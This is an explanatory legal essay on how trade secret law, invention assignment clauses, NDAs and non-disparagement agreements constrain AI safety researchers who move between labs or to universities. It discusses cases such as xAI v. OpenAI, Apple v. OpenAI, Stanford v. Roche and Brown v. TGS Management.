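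In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. OpenAI asked the judge, Rita Lin, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had described actions by its own staff before they left, but none by OpenAI. Li never worked at OpenAI, and by xAI's own account Fraiture had deleted the code before he started there.

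Lin agreed on February 24, 2026, and dismissed the case with leave to amend, so xAI could try again with better allegations. She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. But xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged the copying, or that any of the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

The part of Lin's ruling closest to the researcher's position concerns the finance executive. He had no experience with AI data centers before xAI, so he had presumably learned anything he knew about them there. When xAI raised concerns about confidentiality, he told it in obscene terms to leave him alone. Lin held that neither fact supported an inference that he was using xAI's secrets. Under that reasoning, a worker may learn a whole field from one employer and take a job in it with a competitor, and the competitor is not liable without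 further evidence.

### Asking candidates about past work

xAI's second attempt concentrated on Li's recruitment. It alleged that OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, and that he had given a presentation about how xAI trained Grok 4. xAI said his slides covered training recipes, which methods had given the best results, problems xAI had found in its training, and how it trained the model's behavior. These resemble the settings and failed approaches on the researcher's list more closely than anything else in the case. OpenAI's lawyers said that the presentation never took place.

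Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she wrote that asking Li about his previous work was "a routine part of the hiring process" and did not by itself suggest that OpenAI wanted anything secret. Otherwise, she reasoned, companies could be sued for holding an ordinary job interview.

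xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers must have recognized the secrets when they heard them. Lin found this too speculative. xAI had not shown how much detail Li went into. The first slide bore the words "confidential material", but it was unclear whether the interviewers ever saw or heard them, and they might have thought the label referred to Li's promise to keep his recruitment quiet. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had allegedly received a report marked as confidential with its competitor's name on the cover.

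Lin also held that "acquiring" a secret under the federal act requires some active conduct, so a company that merely hears one has not misappropriated it. That reason would matter even if OpenAI had known. xAI cited a Ninth Circuit decision that had defined acquiring as coming into possession of something, but Lin answered that the decision concerned Idaho's statute and did not settle the question. An appeals court could disagree with her, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was free to appeal, as heise online's *AI secrets* notes.

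The ruling helps labs that hire from each other much more than it helps the people they hire, because Lin decided only whether OpenAI was liable. A researcher who describes her old lab's settings in an interview may still have breached her duty of confidence by disclosing a secret. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reported that Li was still facing his own case even though OpenAI had won.

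The hiring lab breaks the law if it knowingly uses a secret, even though hearing it may have been lawful. Lab A's lawyers can write to the hiring lab to say which information they consider secret, and it can then hardly claim that it had no reason to know the information was secret.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has made the kind of allegations that xAI lacked. Apple (2026) filed its complaint on July 10, naming OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, who runs OpenAI's hardware work, and Chang Liu, an engineer. The complaint alleges that the two men used Apple's confidential information to help OpenAI develop devices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that they also allegedly used it in interviews with Apple staff to learn more, and told new recruits how to avoid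 scrutiny when leaving Apple.

None of this is proved, and OpenAI denies it. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, the company says it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It argues that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving and is treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

If Apple can support its account, its case differs from xAI's in two ways. Apple accuses people who already worked for OpenAI, one of them an executive, which connects the company to the conduct. The alleged interviewers had also worked at Apple. Lin doubted that OpenAI's engineers could have recognized an xAI secret, but Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, would find it hard to claim that he couldn't recognize one of Apple's. Safety teams could face the same problem, because so many researchers have moved among the top labs that a candidate from Lab A may well be interviewed by a panel of her former colleagues.

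On October 13, 2026, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some records on a faster schedule and allowed Apple to question three people under oath. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that he said at a hearing the next day that he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets a "huge ask". According to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices.

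Such an injunction would not show that OpenAI had done anything wrong. If the company is telling the truth, it would lose little by obeying an order not to use information it doesn't have. OpenAI also says that a worker who left Apple for OpenAI and then went back sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported on October 28 that OpenAI must give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools.

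Apple's case is about consumer hardware, and xAI's was mostly about source code, data centers and making models more capable. Neither centers on a safety technique. xAI's came closest, because its first amended complaint listed "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among its secrets, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. But they were one item in a long description of Grok, and Lin's final order doesn't mention them. The judges in these cases therefore haven't had to consider whether the public's interest in a safeguard should affect the outcome. A lab might hesitate to sue over a safety technique, because it would have to explain publicly why a competitor's model should be less safe.

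### Proving use inside a model

Even a lab that knows its files were taken may be unable to show that a competitor used them. Ordinary products often contain visible signs of copying. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a case in which a rival's design software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested copying. A language model offers few such signs. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted together in training, and even its developers can't usually trace an ability back to one training decision. Two labs can also arrive at similar behavior by different methods.

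The evidence that would settle the matter is in the competitor's code, messages and records of experiments. A plaintiff can normally get these only after defeating a motion to dismiss and reaching discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. xAI asked for a six-month pause so that it could use any evidence that emerged from its case against Li. Lin refused, saying that a company must finish investigating before it sues.

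The order against Li protected xAI's secrets by keeping him out of OpenAI, but it also made xAI's case against OpenAI even harder, because he could never have used those secrets there as an employee. A lab that acts quickly against a departing researcher may weaken any later case against the company that tried to hire her.

Courts can accept indirect evidence of copying. In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying source code for a new competitor, AllRide. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code, so its expert testified that AllRide could not have independently developed the abilities it showed in public ten weeks after one of the men left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere, and the expert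 said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. Judge Davila, who is now hearing Apple's case, granted a preliminary injunction.

Lab A could try the same argument if a rival released an excellent classifier ten weeks after hiring the researcher, but the argument would be weaker than WeRide's. The rival probably already had a classifier, its own data and a team of specialists, so a sudden improvement would be less surprising than a new company's working car. AI coding agents also speed up honest development, so an expert's estimate of what is impossible in ten weeks may soon be out of date.

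Lab A would have a better chance of proving its case if it got as far as discovery. A team that finds good settings by itself usually has records of bad ones it tried first. If the rival's records showed that it went straight to Lab A's exact threshold without trying any others, a jury could infer that the threshold came from Lab A. Copied training data might be detectable without access to the rival's records, for example if both classifiers wrongly blocked the same obscure question about yeast.

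### Precautions at the hiring lab

Companies that hire from competitors take steps to avoid trade secret disputes. Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* recommends stringent controls against "cross contamination" by trade secrets. Lawyers typically advise interviewers to tell candidates not to reveal anything confidential. In the offer letter, the recruit promises to bring no files, and the company may check that she has returned her old work laptop and removed her former employer's files from her personal accounts. Some employers also keep a recruit off the project closest to her old one for several months, or forbid colleagues to ask how her former employer did things.

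The ban on files prevents very little that the law allows, and it protects the recruit, as Li's case shows. A warning at the start of an interview also takes little effort.

The hiring lab would go too far if it kept a safety researcher off safety work. That would be much the same restriction that the court in *Whyte* refused to impose, and it would prevent her from using her general skill as well as any secrets. A ban on all talk about her old job would also go too far, because it would cover Lab A's published paper, which anyone may discuss, and the ordinary lessons that an experienced engineer brings to any team.

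A lab may still have sensible reasons to be this careful. A lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins it. OpenAI had to defeat two versions of xAI's complaint, and in Apple's case it has to copy devices and prepare people for questioning before anyone has proved anything. The company's lawyers would get the blame for a lawsuit, but probably not for a safeguard that took three months longer to build. If a safety technique brings in no revenue, its benefit may also seem small next to the risk of a lawsuit.

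It is hard to tell how often labs go this far, since they rarely publish their rules for new staff. The lab staff Albergotti interviewed evidently didn't think that recruits kept quiet, which is some evidence that the rules don't stop much. Precautions may do more to change how knowledge moves than to stop it. A recruit can steer a design away from a mistake in conversation, but she probably won't write a clear account of what Lab A tried. A written account would be more useful to the team, but it would also be much easier for Lab A to find in discovery.

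Lin's order may make this slightly worse. OpenAI won partly because its engineers had no clear reason to think they were hearing secrets. An interviewer who asks "is this confidential?" and is told yes creates evidence that the company knew. Deliberately not asking is risky, because a company is also liable if it had reason to know, but companies still have little incentive to sort the permitted information from the rest.

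The university and the nonprofit will probably be more cautious than the rival lab. A six-person nonprofit can't afford to fight a case long enough for a judge to dismiss it, and if it hopes to test Lab A's models, it also needs Lab A's goodwill. Because it has no one to ask, it may turn down information it could lawfully use.

### The settings, the failures and the idea

The unpublished settings are the easiest of the three for the researcher to judge. The exact values are probably secret, but her judgment about how to look for good ones is skill. At the rival, she may start from a range that any experienced classifier engineer would choose and adjust it based on the results. But if she tells the team to set the threshold at 0.83 because Lab A used that value, she is using a secret.

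She can't choose to forget which approaches failed at Lab A. During Waymo's suit against Uber over self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to have a frontal lobotomy before starting the next job. She can fairly safely say that an approach looks unpromising if she gives reasons that another specialist could have worked out. A detailed account of the four months Lab A spent on a failed approach, including the versions it tried and their scores, is much closer to disclosure. In California, Lab A would need evidence that she had disclosed or used such details, or was threatening to, and her job title would not be enough.

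The monitoring idea is harder to classify. If it is only a hunch about where to look for trouble, it resembles the expertise she may use anywhere. If she has worked out a full design in her head, it looks more like a trade secret, because it is specific and nobody else knows it. Lab A would struggle to prove she had the idea before she left unless she admitted it, though she might have to answer that question under oath. Her contract may settle the matter before trade secret law does.

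## Who owns what a researcher invents

The invention assignment clause in the researcher's contract covers ownership, not secrecy. Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes public, but patents and the copyright in code survive publication. Lab A could therefore publish its classifier's method and code and still keep legal control of both.

But if Lab A publishes a method and never applies for a patent, anyone may use the method, whatever the inventor's contract says.

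### Copyright in the code

When an employee writes something as part of her job, American law treats it as a "work made for hire". The employer counts as the author and owns the copyright from the start, without any assignment. British law gives the employer the copyright in much the same way. Lab A has therefore owned the classifier's code since the researcher wrote it.

Copyright protects written code but not the method it carries out. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1880). Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new bookkeeping system, and his heirs tried to stop a competitor from selling account books that worked in a similar way. The court held that the copyright covered Selden's explanation, and that only a patent could have given him exclusive rights to the system itself. By the same rule, the researcher may write a new program that carries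 out Lab A's published method, but she may not reproduce Lab A's program from memory.

After three years of working with the same code, a researcher might copy parts of it without meaning to. Software companies sometimes deal with this risk by having one group describe what a program must do and a second group, who have never seen the original, write the new version.

Copyright is a poor fit for the rest of item 4. It may cover Lab A's selection and arrangement of training examples, but not a bare number such as the blocking threshold. The US Copyright Office also recognizes copyright only in what a human contributed. If a coding agent wrote part of the classifier with little human direction, Lab A may have no copyright in that part, though it could still keep the code secret.

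### What an assignment clause covers

Under American law, an invention belongs by default to its inventor. The Supreme Court traced this rule to 1790 in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011) and added that a job alone does not transfer an employee's inventions to the employer. Someone hired to make a particular invention does have to transfer ownership to the employer, but a researcher hired more generally to "work on safety" might not, so labs rely on employment contracts.

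Courts sometimes reproduce such clauses in full. One comes from a 2008 contract between Richard Alleshouse, an engineer, and Wave Loch, a company that made artificial surfing waves for water parks. The Federal Circuit quoted it in *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020). The clause covered inventions, improvements, trade secrets and anything open to copyright or patent, whether he conceived them alone or with others, provided they had at least one of three links to the company:

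- He used the company's time, materials or facilities.
- The invention resulted from his work or was "suggested by" it.
- It was "in any way connected" to the company's existing or contemplated business.

The company was to own anything with one of these links as soon as he conceived it, and his duty to assign it continued after he left. Contracts of this kind usually also require employees to report inventions promptly and to list any they made before joining.

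The part of the clause that matters most for a safety researcher is the link to the company's business. Almost any idea about AI is related to what a frontier lab does or might do, so the clause would cover a monitoring method she developed at home on a Sunday, using her own laptop.

Small differences in what an employment contract lists can decide a case. In *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment* (2010), Mattel claimed the idea for the Bratz dolls, which one of its designers had taken to a competitor while he still worked for Mattel. His contract covered inventions, including designs, know-how and discoveries, but did not mention ideas. The Ninth Circuit held that the contract did not clearly cover ideas, and that the trial judge had been wrong to decide the point for Mattel without a jury. The researcher should therefore check whether her contract lists ideas.

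Under section 2870 of California's Labor Code, an employment contract can't give the employer an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time, without the company's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. This protection doesn't apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or to research it is doing or demonstrably expects to do, or if it results from her work there. The employee has to prove that she qualifies. The law would protect a bicycle pump that an engineer at Lab A designed on her own time, but almost certainly not a safety researcher's new method for monitoring models.

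### "Agree to assign" and "hereby assign"

If an employee "agrees to assign" her inventions, she has promised to transfer them later and holds the rights until she does. If she "hereby assigns" future inventions, the rights pass automatically once an invention exists. Stanford University lost a patent case over this difference.

Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988 and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. He was working on a way to measure HIV in patients' blood, and his supervisor arranged for him to learn a laboratory technique at a nearby company, Cetus. To get in, he signed a visitor's agreement that said he "will assign and do hereby assign" to Cetus any ideas and inventions resulting from his access. Over nine months there, he and Cetus employees devised a method of measuring the virus. He took it back to Stanford, where colleagues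 tested and refined it, and the university obtained three patents.

Stanford sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus, for infringing those patents. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, held that Holodniy's rights had gone to Cetus automatically, so he had nothing left to give Stanford. Roche was therefore a co-owner, and Stanford could not sue it.

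Stanford then argued that it owned the invention anyway, because federal money had paid for some of the research. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law on federally funded inventions, lets a university keep rights it already has but does not automatically transfer an inventor's rights to the university.

The court did not review the Federal Circuit's distinction between the two phrases because no party had asked it to. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the distinction made "too much of too little" and called it a "technical drafting trap for the unwary". He argued that under the older rule neither document would have transferred full legal title in advance, and Stanford's claim should have won because it came first. Justice Sotomayor voted with the majority but shared his concerns. The distinction is still the law, though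 the court left itself free to reconsider it.

Holland & Knight's *Universities and Other Federal Contractors Need Assignments to Retain Title to Inventions* (2011) advised institutions to use both phrases, so that the employee promises to assign her inventions and also assigns them immediately. The University of California added "hereby assign" to its form later that year.

### Inventions made after leaving

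Alleshouse left Wave Loch on August 3, 2012. The next day, he started a notebook of ideas for a new company, and in October he and his business partner filed the first applications for what became three patents on surfing attractions. Whitewater, which had taken over Wave Loch's rights, claimed all three patents under the clause in his contract, and the trial judge agreed.

The Federal Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the clause was void under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bars contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful profession. The clause had no time limit and applied even if he used nothing confidential. The court reasoned that anyone who had spent years designing water attractions would naturally look for work in the same field, but a new employer would lose the patents on that person's inventions and might be sued for using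 them. A lab would have the same reason not to hire a safety researcher whose future inventions already belonged to a competitor.

Whitewater objected that dishonest employees could save their best ideas until after they left. The court acknowledged the concern but said employers could address it in other ways, such as requiring staff to disclose inventions and suing those who breach their duty of loyalty.

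The ruling has limits. Both sides accepted on appeal that Alleshouse had conceived the inventions after leaving and had used no confidential information, and a former employer would normally dispute both points. No California appeals court had decided the question, so the Federal Circuit had to predict what the state's highest court would do. But federal trial judges in California had already struck down clauses that lasted only a year. New Jersey's highest court, by contrast, held in 1988 that employers may enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, although it refused to enforce the clause in that case.

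Alleshouse's case left open what happens when an employee has part of an idea at one job and finishes it at the next. The Federal Circuit addressed this in *Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. v. ITC* (2021). Two scientists left Bio-Rad, a maker of laboratory equipment, in April 2012 and founded a competitor, 10X Genomics. According to Proskauer's *Ownership of Inventions by Former Employers*, they began filing patent applications four months later, but nobody conceived one essential part, a kind of gel bead, until January 2013. When 10X accused Bio-Rad of infringing the resulting patents, Bio-Rad claimed to co-own them because the scientists had developed some of the ideas while working there.

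Bio-Rad lost because the court read the contracts as covering only things that could have been protected as intellectual property before the scientists left. An idea does not become the old employer's property just because it later contributed to an invention. Schwabe's *Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. v. International Trade Commission* explains that the scientists' earlier ideas were also too general to make anyone a joint inventor of what 10X patented.

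### The rule in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the Patents Act 1977 determines who owns an employee's invention. Under section 39, it belongs to the employer if she made it in the course of her normal or specially assigned duties and those duties could reasonably be expected to result in an invention. It also belongs to the employer if she made it in the course of her duties and her responsibilities give her a special obligation to advance the business, as a director's would. Any other invention belongs to the employee, and section 42 makes unenforceable any contract term that reduces her rights in it.

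The UK rule is more generous than California's to people whose jobs don't involve inventing. A recruiter at Google DeepMind in London who thought of a new way to monitor models would probably own it, while a recruiter at OpenAI in San Francisco probably would not, because the idea relates to the company's business. A safety researcher gains little from the difference, since inventing safety methods is her normal work.

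Sections 40 and 41 of the UK Patents Act 1977 entitle an employee to a fair share of the proceeds if a patented invention is of "outstanding benefit" to the employer. Awards are rare. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court awarded Ian Shanks £2 million for a blood glucose sensor he invented at Unilever in 1982. A researcher whose lab keeps her method secret can't claim a share under these sections, because they require the employer to have a patent.

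### Moving to a university

Most American research universities require staff to assign to the university any inventions they make on the job or with substantial use of university resources, but usually let academics keep the copyright in their papers. Students who receive no university funding often keep their inventions. Sweden still lets university teachers own their inventions, a rule that most other European countries have abandoned.

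A researcher with a joint appointment may sign a lab's clause and a university's clause that cover the same work. Ownership can then depend on how each clause is worded. In *Omni MedSci v. Apple* (2021), a University of Michigan professor had taken unpaid leave, filed patent applications and assigned the rights to his own company. Under a university bylaw, such patents "shall be the property of the University". Two of the three Federal Circuit judges held that these words did not transfer the patents automatically, so his company could sue Apple. A lab and a university can avoid such disputes by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, which employer will own work on which subjects.

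A professor who spends a summer at Lab A may have less protection against a broad assignment clause than Lab A's own employees. In its suit against Roche, Stanford also argued that section 16600 voided the agreement Holodniy signed at Cetus. The Federal Circuit explained in Alleshouse's case why that argument had failed. Nothing showed that the agreement had held back Holodniy's work, and he was a visitor under an arrangement between two institutions, not an employee of Cetus. California applies a more lenient standard to dealings between businesses.

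If a lab pays for research at a university, the university usually owns what its staff invent, and the lab gets a first chance to license it and a month or more to review papers before publication. If the research has federal funding, the Bayh-Dole Act requires the university to report the invention and decide within two years of reporting it whether to keep the rights. The government gets a free license to use the invention and can in some circumstances require the university to license it to others. A safety technique developed with a federal grant would therefore be available at least to the government's own testers.

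### Using a patented method for research

In the United States, patents mostly do apply to research, though many academics assume they don't. The leading case, *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), began when Duke removed the physicist John Madey as director of a laser laboratory he had built there. He resigned, and the university kept using equipment covered by two patents he owned. Duke argued that its use was experimental.

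The Federal Circuit held that patent law's exception for experiments covers only amusement, idle curiosity and "strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research is part of a university's business because it educates students and attracts grants and staff, and that the university's nonprofit status is irrelevant. On that reasoning, a nonprofit that tests AI models has no exemption either. State universities such as Berkeley have a separate defense because states are generally immune from claims for patent damages, but Stanford, which is private, does not.

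Patent owners seldom sue academics, who have little money and often improve the owner's technology. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed American biomedical researchers in 2005 and found that patents rarely stopped an academic project. Refusals to share materials, such as cell lines, caused much more trouble. The same is probably true of AI safety, where a university is more likely to lack a lab's data and know-how than to lack a patent license.

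British law has a broader exemption. Anyone may use a patented invention for experiments relating to its subject matter, even with a commercial aim. In *Monsanto v Stauffer* (1985), a dispute over a weedkiller, the Court of Appeal held that trials to discover something unknown or to test a hypothesis could qualify, but trials to show a regulator or customer that a product works could not. A London university could therefore test whether Lab A's patented classifier blocks dangerous questions, but could not run it as a routine filter while studying something else.

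### Whether labs patent safety methods

Frontier labs seek patents. *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), by Lumenci, a company that sells patent research, counted 61 Anthropic patents up to September 2025 and described them as mainly about networking, software and computer systems. These categories don't indicate that any of the patents covers a safety method, but they are broad enough to include one.

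A Google DeepMind patent application comes closer. It covers a way of training a model on a new task without making it worse at earlier ones, by limiting how much the training changes the parts of the model that matter most for those earlier tasks. A developer might use something similar to stop later training from weakening a model's safeguards, although the application is about learning in general. The US Patent Office's appeal board found that the application claimed only an abstract idea. In September 2025, a panel that included the head of the office overturned that finding but left another ground for rejection in place.

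Patents are a poor way to protect many safety techniques. The owner has to publish the method, and then can't easily tell whether a competitor is using it, because the competitor runs it on private servers. Some methods also wouldn't qualify for a patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. That ruling might exclude a standard classifier trained on biology questions, but not a new way of training classifiers. Labs that do get patents may want them mainly to deter lawsuits, and OpenAI has promised to use its own only defensively.

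### The method, the code and the idea

The published method is free of trade secret claims, but the researcher can't be certain that it is free of patents. In the United States, Lab A can apply up to a year after its paper appears, and the Patent Office normally keeps an application confidential for eighteen months. An application might therefore stay hidden for two and a half years after publication. In the UK and most of Europe, the paper would defeat any later application. Once Lab A owns the patent, the researcher has no more right to use the method than anyone else, even if she invented it. The risk of a lawsuit is probably small, and greatest at the rival lab.

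Lab A still owns the code after the researcher leaves. She can write her own version of the published method, and if Lab A has released its code under an open-source license, she can use that code on the license's terms.

Who owns the monitoring idea depends on how far she had developed it by her last day. American patent law treats an invention as conceived when the inventor's idea of the complete, working thing is definite enough that building it takes only ordinary skill.

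If she had the full design in her head when she left Lab A, it probably belongs to Lab A. Section 2870 doesn't help her, because the design relates to Lab A's business. If her contract with Lab A contains the words "hereby assign", the university's form comes too late, as Stanford's did. The university could spend a year building and testing the method and then find that Lab A is entitled to the patent. Publishing the design promptly would not solve this, because Lab A would still have a year to apply for a patent in the United States.

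If the researcher had only a hunch that a certain kind of task reveals hidden behavior in models, *Bio-Rad* suggests that the finished method belongs to the university. That decision depended partly on the wording of the contracts, so a clause that expressly lists ideas would give Lab A a better argument.

She might also have worked out one essential part at Lab A and the rest with colleagues at the university. Lab A and the university could then own a patent jointly. In the United States, each co-owner may normally use the invention and license it to others without asking the other, so either could make the method widely available. In the UK, a co-owner may use the invention but needs the other's consent to license it.

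Keeping quiet about the idea may not have helped her. If her contract required her to report inventions, she may have breached it already. Courts can also order someone to hand over an invention that exists only in their mind. Evan Brown, a Texas programmer, told his employer in 1996 that he had thought of a way to convert old machine code into a modern programming language. The company claimed it under his assignment agreement, and the Texas courts ordered him to disclose it.

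Before starting work at the university, she could ask Lab A to give up any claim to the idea. Lab A might well agree if it has no plans for the idea, but she would probably have to describe it first, and Lab A could then decide to keep it.

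## Confidentiality agreements and their exceptions

A researcher's NDA can cover almost any information she has agreed to keep confidential. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, cites an estimate that nearly 90% of American firms use NDAs and that these agreements cover more than half of the workforce.

In a suit over the NDA, Lab A would only have to show that the information met the contract's definition and that she disclosed or used it. It wouldn't have to prove that the information had economic value, or that competitors couldn't readily have worked it out. The classifier's settings would meet almost any definition, and so would a disappointing test score that no competitor could profit from.

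### How NDAs go beyond trade secret law

Employers seldom publish their NDAs, but some become public through lawsuits. For *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 agreements from federal trade secret cases. Of these, 97% covered "confidential" information, while 77% expressly covered trade secrets. About 88% banned using the information as well as disclosing it, so a worker could break the agreement without disclosing anything. Only 4% made an exception for general skill and knowledge. Nearly 40% made no exceptions, even for information that had become public.

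The agreements can also outlast a trade secret, since 93% had no time limit. If another lab published the same blocking threshold, Lab A's trade secret in it would end, but an NDA with no exception for public information would still, by its terms, forbid the researcher to mention it. Nearly half of the agreements let the employer recover its legal fees, which is harder under the DTSA.

Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge that companies that go to court may write broader agreements than most, and only about one in eight of the workers in their sample were technical staff. The figures therefore can't show what a frontier lab's NDA contains, but they show how broad an agreement employers' lawyers are willing to write.

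Some courts enforce such agreements almost word for word. In a 1975 case in Michigan, a software company sued former employees who were competing with it. The judge found that they had used only their own skill and knowledge, so there were no trade secrets to protect. He still held that they had broken their confidentiality agreements and granted an injunction and three years of royalties. He refused to enforce the non-compete in the same contract.

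Most courts are less strict and let an NDA protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but not general skill and knowledge. They often don't distinguish carefully between the two. In 2015, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an NDA against a medical device salesman, even though the trial judge had found that the company was mostly complaining about skills and information he had picked up on the job.

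### Review before publication

Many employment contracts also require staff to get permission before they publish anything about their work. Google's confidentiality agreement, which Hrdy and Seaman quote, requires employees to get "prior written authorization" before disclosing confidential information to any outsider, during or after their employment.

A researcher can break a review clause without revealing anything confidential. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the government all his profits from it. A private lab could not expect such a generous remedy, because the court relied on the special trust the CIA had placed in Snepp.

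The effect of an agreement that requires review before publication depends largely on whether the reviewer can refuse permission to publish. In the late 1980s the pharmacist Betty Dong, at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare a company's thyroid drug with cheaper versions and not to publish without the company's consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked equally well. A leading medical journal was about to print her paper in January 1995 when the company threatened to sue. The university would not defend her, so she withdrew the paper, which appeared in 1997.

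A pre-publication review with a deadline of a month or two does little harm to a safety paper and may catch a working jailbreak in an appendix. But if Lab A's contract requires the lab's consent to publish and sets no deadline, the lab may be able to delay a researcher's papers indefinitely, even after a university hires her.

### *Brown v. TGS Management*

California courts sometimes treat an overbroad NDA as effectively a non-compete. The leading case is *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020). Richard Brown worked for a firm that practiced statistical arbitrage, a heavily computerized form of securities trading. After losing his job, he asked for a ruling that he could compete with TGS without risking two deferred bonuses. He filed with his claim a draft separation agreement that named TGS's clients and disclosed its bonus formula. TGS argued that the filing broke his confidentiality agreement,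 and an arbitrator ruled that he had forfeited about $950,000.

The state appeals court set the award aside. Brown's agreement defined confidential information as anything "used or usable in" the business or relating to it, and defined the business to include analyzing and trading securities in general. It made exceptions only for information generally known in the securities industry and for what he could prove, with written records, that he had known before he joined.

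Khangura and Tedesco's *A Rare Occurrence* explains why the court thought neither exception helped the trader. Statistical arbitrage makes money only while its methods are not generally known, so a trader limited to general knowledge could not work profitably. The court also thought it absurd to demand written records of what he already knew. It held that the agreement barred him from his profession for life and was void under section 16600, the same statute that defeated Wave Loch's claim to Alleshouse's later inventions.

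Lawyers who advise employers have read the ruling differently. Khangura and Tedesco want courts to limit it to its unusual facts, and they suspect the judges were reacting to the loss of nearly a million dollars over a court filing. Anderson and Edelson told employers in *California Court Strikes Down Overbroad Confidentiality Agreement as a de facto Non-Compete* that the ruling should concern them.

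In January 2022 a California trial judge applied *Brown* to Google's agreement, which covered any information that "relates to Google or Google's business" and is not generally known. Google pointed out that nothing in the agreement stopped employees from describing their skills to other employers. The judge held that a restriction could be implicit and ruled against the company. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge, but Google's wording is much closer than the wording in *Brown* to what a technology company would ordinarily write.

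A safety researcher at a frontier lab is in much the same position as Brown, because other labs want to hire her for what she knows that hasn't been published. If her NDA covers everything nonpublic that relates to AI safety, a California court would probably strike it down. The court would probably uphold an NDA limited to the lab's unpublished methods, data and test results, with an exception for general skill. Even if the NDA were struck down, the lab could still sue under trade secret law.

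Wisconsin is unusually strict about non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). If an agreement covers more than trade secrets, the state's courts apply its non-compete statute and are likely to reject a clause with no time limit. In many other states, judges enforce NDAs with little scrutiny. Hrdy and Seaman would reverse that default for employees. An employer relying on an NDA that goes beyond trade secrets would have to prove that the agreement protects information that is actually secret and does not work like a non-compete. That seems right for safety researchers, since a lab would keep its trade secret protection and mainly lose the ability to be vague about what employees must keep confidential.

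### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disclosure clause restricts sharing information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism. The researcher would break the non-disclosure clause by revealing Lab A's blocking threshold, even if she praised it. Writing that Lab A's published safety policy is weak would break the non-disparagement clause, even if she relied only on public facts.

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the passage Willison (2024) quoted that day, anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned). That equity was probably worth millions of dollars for many people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI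 governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's second report, which describes two former employees who had only seven days to decide whether to sign. When one declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI said it could stop him from selling his equity.

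Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Altman also said that the provision should never have been in the documents, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that leaked documents with such terms bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures don't prove that he knew about the provision, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

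On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not. It released them from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized.

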